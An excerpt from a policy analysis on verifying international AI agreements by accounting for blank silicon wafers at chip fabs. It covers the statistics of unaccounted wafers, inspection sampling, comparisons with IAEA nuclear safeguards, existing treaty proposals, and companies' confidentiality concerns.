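| **Book inventory** | **120,000** |
| Closing count | 118,500 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1,500** |

The missing wafers equal 0.5% of starts, so they hardly affect an estimate of how busy the fab is. But they could yield about 49,000 working AI dies, under the same assumptions as before.

A late truck might explain the difference of 1,500 wafers, which is 60 boxes at the usual 25 per box. If the fab booked them on the last day of the quarter but they arrived two days later, the next quarter's account will show a surplus of 1,500 and the two differences will cancel out.

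Poor records of test wafers could also explain the gap. Suppose the fab knows how many wafers it moved to the test pool only to within 5%, or 1,100 wafers. Let each stock count have an uncertainty of 200 wafers and the figure for breakages and returns an uncertainty of 100, and assume the delivery and start records are exact. If the errors are independent,

**σ<sub>MUF</sub> = √(1,100² + 200² + 200² + 100²) ≈ 1,140 wafers**

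A gap of 1,500 is only 1.3 times this uncertainty. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance nearly one time in five. If the fab scanned every wafer entering the test pool, σ<sub>MUF</sub> would fall to 300, and the same gap would be five times the uncertainty. A better test-wafer log would therefore reduce the uncertainty at this fab more than a more careful stock count would.

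Repeated losses become easier to detect over time. If 1,500 wafers went missing every quarter, the total after a year would be 6,000. If the quarterly errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the uncertainty would grow only to about 2,200, so the loss would be 2.7 times the uncertainty. But if the fab misjudged its test wafers in the same direction each quarter, the errors would add up to about 4,400 and the loss would again be unclear.

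A dishonest fab would probably not report the gap. It could claim to have 120,000 wafers in 4,800 boxes when 60 of the boxes were missing or empty. Inspectors who chose about 230 boxes at random to check would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 60, and 55 boxes would give them a 50% chance. They would need to count the wafers and also read the identity codes that manufacturers mark on them, since the fab could fill the boxes with reclaimed wafers.

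The production line needs its own material balance, because the storeroom account could balance perfectly even if the fab were making prohibited chips. A wafer secretly used for an AI processor could appear in that account as an ordinary start.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wafers are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they are separate items with identity codes. The IAEA schedules inspections partly by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon component, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Wafer counts could be scheduled the same way. An advanced chip takes at least 16 weeks from wafer start to final test, so a count every 13 weeks could reveal missing blank wafers before anyone had finished making chips from them.

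The quantities are much less favourable because they are so small. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Sixteen dies of 800 mm² need only half a wafer at 50% yield. A more modest aim would be to cover what satellites can miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance might fail to find data centers with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Making that many processors would take about 310 wafers, or 13 boxes, so an account with an uncertainty of 300 wafers could easily miss them.

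Blank wafers are also cheap compared with the chips made from them. The draft treaty gives the price of 16 H100s as about $500,000, or $31,000 each. One wafer costing about $120 could therefore supply the dies for about $1 million worth of processors, though much of that price covers memory, packaging and profit. The 3,100 wafers needed for 100,000 single-die processors would cost about $370,000, which financial auditors at a large chipmaker might reasonably ignore.

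The number of sites looks manageable. A quarterly count at each of the 400 or more fabs and lines for 300mm wafers would take at least 1,600 visits a year. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Inspectors could also start with the most advanced fabs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) counted fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips at 14 nanometres or finer. These site counts exclude warehouses, trading houses and wafer makers.

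The IAEA compares each shipment of nuclear material with the corresponding receipt, a check it calls *transit matching*. The same check on wafers would expose a fab that left a delivery out of its records, unless the wafer maker left it out too. A government with authority over both companies could order them to omit it.

Inspectors could extend the account back to the wafer maker's production, but sawing and polishing turn much of the crystal into waste, which makes the account more like one for bulk material. Suppose a wafer maker delivers 6 million wafers a year and can close its balance to within 0.2%, the IAEA's expected figure for an enrichment plant. The uncertainty would be 12,000 wafers, nearly four times the 3,100 in the example. Detecting a joint deception as small as 3,100 wafers would require evidence that neither company controls, such as data from inspectors' own instruments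 in the fab.

### What proposals for AI agreements would monitor

Baker describes the most detailed system for checking fabs. Inspectors could detect under-reported production with instruments on a fab's machines, checks on its purchases of materials and permanent monitoring of what left the site. To find secret fabs, they would monitor suppliers' sales. Applied to wafers, these measures would cover both the supplier's sales and the fab's purchases. But the regular accounts Baker proposes cover AI chips and chip-making machines, so they would not show how many blank wafers a fab had in stock.

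Nuclear monitoring shows why supplier records matter. According to Baker, an early IAEA system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The 2015 agreement with Iran also required approval for many nuclear-related purchases and monitoring of uranium mines and mills. An equivalent for chips would require approval for wafer purchases and inspectors in wafer plants.

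More recent proposals mention wafers or stocks only briefly. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list silicon wafers among the materials that authorities could restrict, and suggest fab inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips. They rate both measures as medium in technological readiness, meaning that implementing them would take significant effort.

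Scher and Thiergart come closest to proposing stock counts. They include "inventory audits" in fab inspections but do not specify what inspectors would count. They estimate that a system for tracking raw materials and components would take one to three years to develop, but doubt whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. That doubt applies more to ordinary polished wafers than to leading-edge epitaxial wafers, which have fewer makers and users.

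Other proposals concentrate on later stages or different inputs:

- The draft treaty's commentary gives the most advanced lithography machines as an example of the "key inputs" to monitor.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would trace critical tools and components, and register fabs' production volumes and sales.
- *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would track processed wafers from the fab onwards, holding the last recorded owner responsible for any that disappeared.
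- *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing AI chips.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of finished chips to nuclear material accounting. It also cites research on customs data that uses the codes for chips and heat-treatment machinery, rather than the one for blank wafers.

None of these measures provides a regular account of blank-wafer stocks. This gap matters more if verifiers have to rely on suppliers' records than if an agreement gives inspectors permanent access to fabs, where they could count starts and finished chips directly. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its fabs may also refuse to let them count its blank wafers.

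Even with full access, a stockpile of blank wafers would help a state that decided to leave an agreement. The draft treaty's optional cap on yearly chip production is meant partly to stop states from preparing for a quick exit. Limiting the stockpile to perhaps two months' use would serve a similar purpose by shortening the time a fab could run after foreign suppliers stopped deliveries.

### Why companies would object, and possible answers

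Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, but for wafer records the legal and commercial obstacles may be larger. A supplier that knew a customer had only two weeks of wafers left could demand a higher price. Start logs could show a rival which products were selling well, and might reveal military orders.

Many companies have also promised each other secrecy. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) cites research showing that leading firms use trade-secret terms and non-disclosure agreements to keep their suppliers from sharing information.

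The US government's request for data during the 2021 chip shortage shows what companies may be willing to share. The government asked chipmakers and their customers about stocks, order backlogs, delivery times and purchasing. Answering was voluntary, but *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reported that officials considered using a Cold War-era law to compel answers. Some people in Taiwan and South Korea feared the loss of trade secrets, according to The Japan Times (2021), and some in China were concerned that the United States might use the data to sanction Chinese firms.

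The U.S. Department of Commerce said it received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. But BNN Bloomberg reported that TSMC included no customer-specific information and that Samsung withheld customer data because of its contracts. Companies may therefore be more willing to declare their own stocks than to identify their customers. Stock declarations would help estimate total starts, but a verifier also needs to know whose chips are on the wafers to tell AI processors from other products.

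Rivals can also break competition law in the United States and the European Union by exchanging sensitive information about prices, sales or stocks, because it makes collusion easier. The risk is greater in industries with few large suppliers, such as wafer making. A legal duty to report to a public body would avoid much of this problem, provided that the body didn't pass one company's data to another. It could also make confidentiality agreements less of an obstacle, since they often allow disclosures that the law requires.

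A neutral body could collect the records and publish only totals, much as an independent financial firm does for SEMI. In 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need* similarly gave medians for buyers' chip inventories rather than individual companies' figures.

Totals conceal each company's sales only if enough companies contribute. If the body reported deliveries of 575,000 leading-edge epitaxial wafers in a month, a company that had supplied 300,000 would know that its competitors had supplied 275,000. If it had only one serious competitor, it would know that competitor's sales almost exactly. To prevent this, the body might have to combine several types of wafer, delay publication or withhold the figure.

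Publishing only totals also makes verification harder, because one fab's missing wafers could go unnoticed in a national figure. Inspectors would need to see each fab's records, even if other governments were told only whether the account balanced within an agreed margin. Those governments would have to trust the inspectors, so the inspection body might need staff from rival states.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure. It argues that privacy-preserving methods could ease this tradeoff for data centers. A simple version might work for fabs. Each day the fab would send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its start log, which would commit the fab to the log's contents without revealing them. Inspectors could later choose entries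 at random, read them inside the fab and confirm that nobody had changed them. The fingerprint couldn't show that an entry was true when the fab made it, so inspectors would still have to compare the entries with the wafers.
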